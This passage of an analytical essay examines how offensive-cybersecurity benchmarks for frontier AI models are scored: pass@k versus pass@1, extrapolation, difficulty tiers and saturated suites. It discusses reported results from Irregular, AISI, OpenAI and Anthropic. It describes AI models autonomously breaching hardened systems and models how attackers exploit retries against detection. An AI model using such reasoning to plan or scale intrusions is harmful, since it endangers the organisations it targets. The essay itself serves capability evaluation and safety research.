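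The pass@k estimator is right on average but can still be very noisy. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), it should be used only when the attempts are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. When n equals k, the estimate for a task is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise, which is the "solved at least once" rule. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) derive the variance in this case as (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ. For a task with a 7% solve rate, the standard error of pass@10 from ten attempts is about 50 percentage points, as large as it can be. A hundred attempts would reduce it to about 13 points.

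### Models with the same pass@1

A suite's average pass@1 doesn't determine its pass@k. Suppose two models both average 10% on pass@1. One has a 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The other always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is still 10%, and more attempts won't raise it.

Real models usually lie somewhere in between. For example, a Beta(1, 9) distribution of solve rates also averages 10%, but has most tasks near zero and a few much higher. With that distribution, pass@k is k/(k + 9), so pass@10 is 53%. Putting the suite's average solve rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives the highest pass@k possible with that average, which the model reaches only if every task is equally hard for it.

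The ranking of two models can also depend on k. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others has a higher pass@1 than a model with a 10% chance of solving each task. With three attempts per task, the second model scores higher, at 27% against 20%. It is less useful for any particular job but can solve a much wider range of tasks, and a developer who looked only at pass@1 would judge it to be further from the threshold.

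Training can produce this kind of trade-off. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on 33 of its own successful attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. After ten passes through this data, the model's pass@1 had risen on the tasks it had practised, but its solutions had become less varied and its pass@k for larger k was lower. The temperature setting has a similar effect. For one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Testers who choose settings that make single attempts reliable may therefore underestimate what the model could do in a hundred attempts.

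### Extrapolating to more attempts

An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than the testers did, but the estimator from Chen and colleagues only covers values of k up to n, the number of attempts the testers ran. Estimating pass@k for larger k requires an assumption about how it grows with k.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that pass@k on mathematics and programming problems often follows a curve of the form

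pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k⁻ᵇ)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Once a model solves most tasks, this means that doubling the number of attempts cuts the unsolved share by a roughly constant factor. Some combinations of model and tasks didn't fit the curve.

That pattern is odd, because on a single task the chance of failing every attempt falls much faster. At a 10% solve rate, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 12% after twenty, because doubling the attempts squares it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual tasks and traced the slower growth of the average to a small share of tasks with extremely low solve rates. The easier tasks are soon solved, and nearly all further progress then depends on the hardest ones. In the Beta(1, 9) example, the unsolved share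 is 9/(k + 9), which is 8.3% after 100 attempts and 4.3% after 200. If the model had a 10% chance at every task, the unsolved share would be about 0.003% after 100 attempts.

Extrapolation therefore depends on the tasks whose solve rates testers can measure least well. After 30 failures, testers can't distinguish a task with a true solve rate of 1% from an impossible one, but the model would have a 95% chance of solving the 1% task at least once in 300 attempts.

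Kazdan and colleagues compared ways of extrapolating pass@k. The most common is to estimate pass@k for each k up to n and fit a straight line to the logarithms. They object that these estimates differ in precision and aren't independent, since they all come from the same attempts. In their tests, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%. Their own method assumes that the tasks' solve rates follow a beta distribution, finds the one that best fits the success counts, and calculates pass@k from it. It also gives more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because easy tasks add almost no information at large k. They checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem on mathematics, programming contests and harmful prompts, and their method's predictions came closest.

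This method is harder to apply to a cyber suite, which may have only a couple of dozen tasks from which to estimate the shape of the distribution. The model may also be unable to solve some of those tasks however often it tries, and a challenge against a real system with no planted flaw may not have a solution. Under a beta distribution, every task has some chance of success, so predicted pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. The method is therefore likely to overstate what a very persistent attacker could do, though overstating this is safer than understating it.

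For a claim of inability, testers can use the rule for runs of failures, which doesn't require choosing a distribution. After n failures, the highest solve rate p that the rule allows is the one at which (1 − p)ⁿ is 5%. A model with that solve rate also has a 5% chance of failing all of the next n attempts, so n failures are compatible with a 95% chance of at least one success in the next n. To show that pass@k is below 10%, testers need about 28 times k failures (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9). Thirty failures are enough to show that an attacker's chance of success in one attempt is below 10%, but showing the same for thirty attempts would take about 850.

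### Unequal numbers of attempts

"Solved at least once" counts aren't comparable between models that had different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list the values of k in earlier cyber tests: 3 for Cybench, a public suite of 40 challenges, 5 for another public suite called NYU CTF, 10 in a joint UK and US government test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This table gives the chance that a model solves a task at least once under some of those rules:

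| Solve rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 12 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 72% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | >99% | >99% |

A model with a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would solve about 14% of a suite at least once with three attempts per task, and 79% with thirty. The extra attempts alone produce this difference, which is larger than most of the improvements that developers report from one model to the next.

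Readers can correct for this if testers publish the number of successes and attempts for each task, since thirty attempts per task give a good estimate of pass@3. Readers can't recover the solve rates from the number of tasks solved alone, because a task counts as solved whether the model succeeded in one of thirty attempts or in all thirty.

### Irregular's tests of Sol and Astra

Irregular reports both kinds of score for two of its suites. Its Atomic Challenges are self-contained tasks in three domains: attacks on simulated networks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion (avoiding detection by security tools). According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, experts design each task to test a single skill, and the company keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them from public write-ups.

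Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a suite of longer attacks based on real incidents. Each scenario has many steps that depend on one another, and the environments include simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Irregular built the suite because models that did well on separate tasks often failed when they had to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

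Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives Sol's first results. Irregular's later report on GPT-6 Astra gives new averages for Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a new count of the scenarios Sol solved.

| | Sol, first report | Sol, second report | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic tasks solved at least once | 22 of 22 | not given | 20 of 22 |
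| Network attack simulation, average | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation, average | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion, average | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios solved at least once | 7 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench, average | 28% | 27% | 59% |

Which model looks better on the Atomic Challenges depends on the measure. Sol solved every task at least once and Astra missed two, but Astra's averages were higher than Sol's in two domains and about level in the third. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also solved all the Atomic tasks, so a newer model could only match that count or fall below it.

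Astra's two unsolved tasks were almost certainly evasion tasks, because it averaged 100% in the other two domains and a task that is never solved lowers its domain's average. Irregular doesn't say how many of the 22 tasks involve evasion. If there were seven, and each counted equally, Astra would have averaged about 73% on the five it solved. Sol's average across all the evasion tasks was about the same as Astra's, but Sol solved every one of them some of the time. On this reading, Astra solved fewer evasion tasks but was more reliable on the ones it solved.

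Chance could also explain the two misses. If Astra had a 5% chance of solving either task on each attempt and made ten attempts at each task, it would fail both 36% of the time. Irregular doesn't publish the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the two models got the same number or how surprising the misses are.

On CyScenarioBench, Astra scores higher than Sol on both measures. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, the average solve rate equals the share of scenarios solved at least once multiplied by the average solve rate on those scenarios. For Sol in the second report, the average solve rate of 27% is 60% multiplied by 45%. For Astra, the average of 59% is 90% multiplied by about 66%. Astra therefore solved more of the scenarios at least once, and was also more reliable on the ones it could solve.

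### The fall in Sol's averages

Sol's averages on the Atomic Challenges fell by four to six points between the two reports, and Irregular gives no reason. OpenAI says in a general note that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. A different version could explain the drop, but OpenAI doesn't say that Irregular tested one for Sol. A weaker version alone also wouldn't explain why Sol's share of solved FrontierCyber challenges rose from 10% to 15% between the same reports.

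The test conditions may have changed as well. In the first round, Sol solved one challenge by noticing a fix that developers had added to a software project 55 minutes before the run started, so it must have had access to very recent outside material. For the Astra round, OpenAI says Irregular reported working without public internet access. If the Atomic Challenges were also run without internet access, Sol's averages might have dropped for that reason, but neither company says so.

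CyScenarioBench went from 11 scenarios to 10. Sol's two results on the benchmark are consistent with each other if Irregular dropped a scenario that Sol had solved in roughly 30% to 50% of attempts.

The fall on the Atomic Challenges may be no more than chance, but we can't tell without the missing attempt counts. Suppose each domain has about seven tasks. With ten attempts per task, the standard error of the difference between two rounds could be as large as 3 points for network attacks, 5 for vulnerability research and 8 for evasion, so each fall could easily be chance. With a hundred attempts per task, the errors would be about a third as large, and chance would be a poor explanation for the falls in network attacks and vulnerability research.

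Astra's apparent progress also depends on which Sol average is used as the baseline. In vulnerability research, Astra scored 15 points above Sol's second average but only 9 above its first. In evasion, it scored one point above the second average and four below the first.

### Attackers who can retry

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle pick the best of k attempts. One of their models solved 37.7% of programming problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and tests to identify a correct program. When they picked one of the 100 using the model's own confidence, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit came from being able to check the programs.

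Hacking often provides such a check, because an attacker who has gained access to a system or decrypted a file knows it immediately. Wei and colleagues argue that this, together with the money to be made, makes repeated attempts a realistic strategy. They use pass@k for targets that an attacker can reset after a failure, and pass@1 for targets that keep a record of failures. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can reset it every time. An attacker can't do this with a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, or with a server that blocks a suspicious address.

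Most real targets probably fall between these extremes, since a failure might or might not raise the alarm. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that each failure has a probability d of ending the attack, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying. The chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If failures are never noticed, d is 0 and any model with some chance of success eventually succeeds. If every failure is noticed, d is 1 and the formula gives p, which is pass@1. With a 5% solve rate and a 10% chance that each failure is noticed, the attacker succeeds about 34% of the time, roughly the same as with eight safe attempts. A model with a 50% solve rate would succeed 91% of the time against the same defences. Better detection reduces the risk from the weaker model far more than the risk from the reliable one.

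Reliability also matters when steps are chained. A model that has a 50% chance at each of five steps, and can't repeat any of them, completes the chain only 3% of the time. If it can try each step up to five times, it completes the chain 85% of the time. So a high pass@k on single tasks may carry over to a long attack where the model can retry without being detected, but not to one where each step has to work the first time. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 matched the technical depth of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 on bounded tasks, but was less reliable and solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. It often got through the early stages of an attack but failed to carry that progress through the rest.

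On a suite like CyScenarioBench, "solved at least once" also gives the model an advantage a real intruder wouldn't have. Testers start every attempt with a fresh environment, while a real company's staff might notice a failed intrusion and watch for the next one. Sol solved 60% of the scenarios at least once, but for an attacker with one chance at one company, the 27% average is more relevant. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can move on to another after each failure, and the expected number of victims is then proportional to pass@1.

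The two conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold seem to need different measures. The first concerns finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them. An attacker can do much of this privately, on a copy of the software, with as many attempts as the budget allows, so pass@k with a large k suits this condition. The second concerns carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target, where failures are more likely to have consequences, so pass@1 on complete attacks is closer to what the wording describes.

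OpenAI has used both pass@1 and pass@k. It chose pass@1, averaged over three runs, for CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications with flaws that OpenAI's experts consider relatively straightforward. It wanted to measure consistency, which affects how much an attack costs and whether the model could avoid defences that look for large numbers of attempts. For SRE-Bench, in which a model works out how a program functions without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and Sol 68.7%. OpenAI also reports the total tokens used in all four attempts, so readers can compare the extra tokens with the gain in challenges solved.

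Even pass@k can underestimate a determined attacker, because it treats every attempt as a fresh start. Wei and colleagues had a model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, based on what had gone wrong, and it solved more challenges than it did in the same number of independent attempts. With less than $36 of computing time, the best of their methods raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%. The model was small and the challenges came from a competition for high-school students, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems. The pass@k estimator doesn't apply to these attempts because they aren't independent, so testers have to run the whole sequence and count how often it succeeds.

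### Reporting successes and attempts

Publishing the number of successes and attempts for every task would resolve most of these difficulties. Readers could then calculate pass@1, the share of tasks solved at least once, and pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts. They could also see whether a model with a low average solves every task occasionally or a few tasks every time. The UK institute already reports these counts for one range, The Last Ones, where Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Sol's pass@1 is therefore 70% and its pass@3 is 99%, compared with 20% and 53% for GPT-5.5.

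A company with private tasks, such as Irregular, could publish these counts under anonymous labels without revealing what the tasks contain. If it preferred to publish only summaries, the average solve rate, the number of tasks solved at least once and the number of attempts per task would be enough to avoid the worst misreadings. If testers follow the advice of Kazdan and colleagues and make more attempts at the hardest tasks, the company would need to list the number of attempts for each task. Otherwise, a task solved once in 200 attempts would count the same as one solved once in five.

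## What difficulty tiers add, and when they mislead

Per-task results also show which tasks a model fails, which an average over a mixed suite hides. Testers therefore divide suites into difficulty tiers, groups of tasks they judge to be about equally hard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its suite of narrow cyber tasks, which each test a specific skill, into four tiers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the number of tasks per tier in the 70-task version AISI uses for comparisons over time: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts.

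A model that always solved the two lower tiers and nothing else would average 61% on this suite. A model that succeeded in 61% of its attempts in every tier would have the same average but be much closer to a threshold that describes sophisticated attacks. The average also depends little on the hardest tasks, since a model that went from solving no expert tasks to solving all of them would raise its average by only 11 points.

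### Ways of assigning difficulty

The simplest method is to ask experts. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a structured way of doing this for long attack scenarios. Before any model attempts a scenario, its designers split it into steps and score each step from 0 to 10 on five skills, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, using tables that describe what each score means. They then combine the scores:

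step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the scores for the n skills. The hardest skill has the most influence on the result, so two skills at 3.0 give a step score of 3.7 rather than their sum of 6. The same formula combines the steps into a scenario score, and the designers add at most two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation. Scores below 4 count as Easy, 4 to 6.9 as Medium, 7 to 8.9 as Hard, and 9 or more as Expert.

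Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and has colleagues review the scores. Small disagreements matter because the scale is roughly exponential. In the formula, one step at 5.0 counts as much as nearly three steps at 4.0. Scenarios in the same tier can also be hard for different reasons. Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, has no step above 3.4, but the whole scenario scores 5.4. A model that can do each step but loses track of long plans might fail this scenario and still solve a Medium one that has a single demanding step.

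Organisers run capture-the-flag competitions for school pupils, university students and professionals, and these levels can serve as difficulty tiers. But the labels describe whole events, which usually include both easy and hard challenges. All 40 tasks in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) come from professional-level competitions, yet the first human team to solve the easiest task took 2 minutes, while the first to solve the hardest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. Readers therefore learn little from a solve rate on "professional" tasks unless they know which tasks they were.

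AISI defines its tiers by the experience a person would typically need: roughly one to three years for apprentice tasks, three to ten for practitioner tasks and more than ten for expert tasks. These descriptions are easy to relate to thresholds such as Amazon's, which refers to a moderately skilled attacker. But years of experience are an imprecise measure of skill, because someone with ten years in web security may be a beginner in cryptography, and the suite covers both. The boundaries have also varied, as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published earlier, equates apprentice level with less than one year of experience.

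That report also shows how a tier name can mislead. It says that a model completed expert-level tasks for the first time in 2025, while the best models were completing apprentice-level tasks only 50% of the time on average. Completing any expert-level task was enough to reach that milestone, so it did not show that the model could reliably complete tasks in the lower tiers.

Zhang and colleagues rank their tasks by first solve time, the time the first human team took to solve a task in competition. This measurement doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the task, but it does depend on which teams entered. Suppose each team's solving time follows an exponential distribution with the same average, T. The fastest of m teams then takes T/m on average, so the same task looks ten times easier in a competition with ten times as many teams. Teams may also start with a different challenge, which adds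 delay unrelated to difficulty. Testers can avoid some of these problems by timing individual experts under controlled conditions, which gives a continuous scale instead of tiers.

### Fewer tasks in each tier

Splitting a suite into tiers makes each score less precise because each tier has fewer tasks. The table shows the 95% Wilson interval around an observed score of 50%. It counts each task as a single result, which is appropriate if a model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

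| Tier in AISI's 70-task suite | Tasks | Interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 29% to 71% |
| Apprentice | 25 | 32% to 68% |
| Practitioner | 19 | 29% to 71% |
| Expert | 8 | 22% to 78% |
| Whole suite | 70 | 39% to 61% |

The expert tier probably matters most for a threshold, and it has the widest interval. Reporting four scores also makes it more likely that at least one is misleading by chance. If the four 95% intervals were independent, at least one would miss its true value about 19% of the time.

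The institute's full suite has more expert tasks, but still few, probably 21. Digital Watch gives average pass rates on that tier of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts. That would be five attempts at each of 21 tasks, and the institute made five attempts per expert task when it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026.

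If so, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three attempts out of 105. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's score would be about ± 9 points if every attempt were independent, and ± 19 if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. The lead is far too small to rank the two models. The order is also unclear from the AI Security Institute's own figures, because in April it reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score.

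The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is uncertain because it amounts to only four tasks out of 21. If the gap came entirely from four tasks that GPT-5.5 always solved and GPT-5.4 never did, there would be a one in eight chance of all four favoring the same model even if the two were equally good.

### Whether models find the same tasks hard

Difficulty tiers help to place a model relative to a threshold only if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. This was true of Cybench in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on it without hints. No model solved a task with a first solve time longer than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. At that time, the longest first solve time among the tasks a model solved was a good summary of its ability.

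The AI Security Institute has since found exceptions in both directions. Models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard. GPT-5.5 seems to be an example. With enough tokens, it succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, yet it failed 29% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. If both results come from the same set of tasks, the expert-level tasks it failed would take a human expert less than eight hours.

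Unequal test conditions can hide or exaggerate differences between tiers. In the April tests, recent models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower tiers and up to 50 million on the two upper ones. With equal budgets, scores would probably have fallen more steeply from the lower tiers to the upper.

How much it matters that a model fails easy tasks while passing hard ones depends on what the threshold describes. Irregular suggests that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability at that step. This reasoning suits a threshold about helping human attackers, because a person can do the easy steps that the model fails. For a threshold about autonomous attacks, one failed easy step may stop the attack, so success on expert tasks is weaker evidence unless the model is also reliable on the lower tiers.

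### FrontierCyber's four tiers

FrontierCyber is a harder case because nobody knows in advance how to solve its challenges. According to *FrontierCyber*, Irregular gives a model a fixed objective on a real system, such as a phone or a database, without planting a flaw or suggesting a route. Before any model runs, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have already examined the software, how strong its defences are and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite tiers.

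Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the suite:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. To judge whether chance could explain this, we need the number of challenges in each tier, which Irregular doesn't give for the three lower tiers. But if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, then to fit them and the totals, Easy must have between 35 and 49 challenges, Medium roughly 80 to 125, and Hard roughly 45 to 105. For example, 43, 107 and 69 fit exactly.

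Astra scores 9 points higher on Hard than on Medium, but with those sizes the standard error is about 7 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. It scores 33 points higher on Easy than on Medium, with a standard error of about 9 points, so that difference is almost certainly real. For Astra, then, Easy challenges are easier than the others, but there is no sign that Hard ones are harder than Medium ones. Sol's scores show no ordering by tier, although its true solve rate could still be up to about 10 points higher on Easy than on Hard.

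Sol solved 17% of the Hard challenges but only 14% of the Easy ones. Assuming that a model with that score on Hard challenges could solve nearly all the Easy ones would therefore greatly overestimate Sol's performance on the Easy tier.

The scores may be flat for several reasons. A challenge without a planted flaw is solvable only if the system happens to contain a usable one, and Irregular can only estimate how likely that is. The features that make a challenge hard for models may also differ from those that slow down human researchers. Because the suite combines the same kinds of systems with different objectives, several challenges may share a flaw, which would make the standard errors above too small.

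The choice of scaffold may also have affected the pattern. In its earlier report on Sol, Irregular gave the success rate of whichever scaffold performed best. Picking the best of several results tends to inflate a score, especially when the results are noisier. If Irregular chose the scaffold separately for each tier, this would raise the scores of small tiers more than those of large ones, because small tiers have noisier results.

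Despite these problems, the tiers show where a model improved, which isn't visible from the total. Astra solved 52 more challenges than Sol. Between a third and a half of the additional challenges were Easy, although Easy challenges make up only about a fifth of the suite, so much of Astra's progress was in the tier furthest from a threshold about hardened targets. But its solve rate on Hard challenges was also more than double Sol's.

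### Zero out of seven

OpenAI confirms that the suite has seven Elite challenges and that neither model solved any of them. If we treat the seven as a random sample of Elite challenges, the rule for runs of failures gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%, on each model's success rate. A model that could solve a third of all Elite challenges might therefore have solved none of these seven. To get the limit below 10%, Irregular would need 29 Elite challenges without a success.

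Astra and Sol both failed all seven Elite challenges, but Astra's result is stronger evidence that the Elite tier is harder. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have had a 39% chance of solving each and only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, which suggests that Elite challenges are harder for it. Sol would have had a 17% chance of solving each and a 27% chance of failing all seven, so its result gives little reason to think that Elite challenges are harder for it than the rest of the suite.

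Astra's zero on the Elite tier does not show that it was below a threshold about hardened targets. Irregular itself observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but in the expert-led tests behind OpenAI's Critical verdict, Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without guidance. It took 29 hours to defeat a version of the browser that lacked some defences and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It could also divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are further copies of a model working in parallel.

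These results are consistent with each other. The model could fail seven times and still have a substantial success rate, and Irregular may have given it less time or a weaker scaffold.

### Why Sol's total changed

Irregular's first report on Sol gives a FrontierCyber total of 19 of 197 challenges, and the later report on Astra gives Sol's total as 34 of 226. The suite changed between the two reports. Irregular ties every result to a snapshot, which records the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules used at the time, and the later snapshot has 29 more challenges.

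The additional challenges alone are unlikely to explain the rise. If Irregular had kept the original 197 and Sol's results on them had stayed the same, Sol would have had to solve 15 of the 29 new ones, more than half, after solving only 10% of the originals. Chance could explain the rise. If the two totals came from separate random samples of challenges, a difference at least this large would arise about 9% of the time.

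Some of the original challenges may also have become easier, because once researchers publish a previously unknown flaw, a model may be able to look it up instead of discovering it. For this reason, Irregular warns against comparing one model's June results with another's September results, even on the same snapshot. A different version of Sol or different test conditions might also have contributed, as they might have to the fall in its Atomic averages.

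How fast hacking ability seems to be growing depends on which total is used. Astra's 38% is four times Sol's first score but only two and a half times its second. The second comparison is better because both scores come from the same snapshot. By Irregular's own standard, though, the two models should also have run at the same time. Its report on Astra gives no dates for the runs.

### When models' results define the tiers

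Irregular revises its difficulty estimates after the runs, based on verified solutions, partial progress and the techniques the models used. Some correction makes sense, since the predictions are uncertain and did not correctly rank the challenges by difficulty for Sol. But if testers use a model's results to decide which tasks are hard, they can't use the same results to show that the model fails hard tasks.

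Suppose 100 challenges are equally hard, and a model has a 30% chance of solving each. It makes one attempt at each and solves 30. If the testers label those 30 Easy and the other 70 Hard, the model appears to score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. On a second attempt, the same model will average about 30% on both. The testers might then report a breakthrough on Hard challenges even though the model has not changed.

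Relabelling could also make the margin look permanently large. If testers moved every challenge out of the Elite tier once a model had solved it, every model would score zero on Elite, however capable it was.

Irregular's method reduces this risk by considering how a model succeeded as well as whether it did. If a model solves a Hard challenge by exploiting an obvious flaw that the designers overlooked, lowering the rating is reasonable. If it succeeds by combining several new flaws, the challenge was probably as hard as predicted, and the success is evidence of ability. Human experts check these judgements, which brings back some of the subjectivity of expert scoring.

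Circular labelling probably didn't affect the published scores for Sol and Astra. Irregular grouped those results by predicted difficulty, and Sol's scores were nearly equal across the three lower tiers. If Irregular had relabelled the challenges according to what Sol could solve, Sol would have scored much higher on Easy than on Hard.

Testers can recalibrate difficulty tiers without circularity by using one group of models to set the ratings and another to report scores. This works less well if the models are similar, because they may succeed and fail on the same challenges for reasons that have little to do with difficulty for an attacker. Publishing the original tiers alongside the revised ones would let readers check whether a change in a tier's score came from the model or from the new labels.

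## Suites where models solve nearly everything or nothing

Difficulty tiers help little when a model solves every task in a suite or none of them. A suite is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, models of very different ability all score close to zero.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests designed to stay hard for years now saturate within months. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

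### Why scores in the middle are the most informative

Near 0% or 100%, even a large change in ability barely moves the score. Scores in these ranges still look precise because their standard errors are small. With 100 attempts, the standard error of a solve rate is 5 points at 50% and only 1 point at 99%.

The same improvement in a model's odds of success, meaning its ratio of successes to failures, is harder to detect when the model already solves nearly everything. Doubling odds of 1 to 1 raises the solve rate from 50% to 67%, while doubling odds of 49 to 1 raises it only from 98% to 99%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, testers would need about 130 attempts with each of the two models being compared in the first case and about 2,400 with each in the second.

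A common statistical model uses the logarithm of the odds as its measure of ability. If a model makes n attempts at equally hard tasks and solves each with probability p, the standard error of its estimated ability is roughly

1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

For a given number of attempts, the standard error of a model's estimated log-odds of success is smallest when its success rate is 50%. At 99% or 1% it is about five times as large, so testers need about 25 times as many attempts for the same precision.

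If every attempt succeeds, the results put no upper limit on the model's ability. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts put the true solve rate above 97% (odds of at least 33 to 1), but a model with odds of a million to 1 would almost certainly produce the same result. Likewise, a hundred failures put no lower limit on ability.

A score near 100% therefore gives only a lower bound on ability, and the margin could be anywhere from zero to the full distance between the suite's tasks and the threshold. A score near 0% gives only an upper bound, which implies some margin if the tasks are easier than what the threshold describes, but not if they are just as hard. Irregular makes a similar point about Sol's low success rates on FrontierCyber, because each solved challenge was a successful attack on a current, commonly used system.

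Testers can shift the range in which a suite is informative by changing how many attempts they count. Pass@1 is the better measure when models solve nearly everything, and pass@k with a large k is better when they solve almost nothing. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench, a suite of 262 reverse-engineering challenges derived from 19 programs, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. A better model could therefore gain 12 points at pass@1 but could solve only two more challenges at pass@4. With thirty attempts, even a model that solves each task only 14% of the time would score about 99%.

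### Cybench

Cybench, a public suite of 40 professional-level challenges from Zhang and colleagues, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in about two years. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 12.5% (5 of the 40 tasks), followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passing 17%, later Claude Opus models scoring in the 60s, 70s and 90s, and Mythos Preview reaching 100%.

These figures can't be treated as a single series, because AI World doesn't say how many attempts per task the models had for the earlier scores. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet thirty attempts per task in its own tests. If 17% was the model's pass@1, its pass@30 could have been anywhere from 17% to almost 100%, depending on how its successes were spread over the tasks.

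The last part of the rise in scores is easier to follow. The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, charts pass@1 for four models, and a transcription on GitHub gives the values. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints. The failure counts below follow from the rounded scores.

| Model | pass@1 | Attempts per task | Implied failures |
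|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 30 | about 115 of 1,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 30 | about 42 of 1,050 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 30 | at most 5 of 1,050 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 10 | at most 1 of 350 |

The two accounts differ on whether Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on single attempts. AI World says that it reached about 100% on pass@30 and that Mythos Preview was the first to do so on a single attempt, but the transcribed chart shows Opus 4.6 at 100% on pass@1. The pass@30 figure is consistent with the chart, since a model that succeeds on every attempt also has a pass@30 of 100%. Both accounts are second-hand, but the chart is better evidence because it compares all four models on the same measure. Opus 4.6 had most likely reached the ceiling on single attempts, which would also explain why its system card, as AI World quotes it, called Cybench "no longer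 useful for tracking capability progression".

The seven-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is larger than it looks, because the odds of success tripled, from about 8 to 1 to 24 to 1. The same change in odds would have taken a model from 50% to 75%. Cybench scores did not improve between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and was the first model to finish. A developer with only the Cybench scores would have concluded that the two models were equally far from any threshold.

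### OpenAI's retired tests

On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In September 2026, OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag suite and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because models had saturated both.

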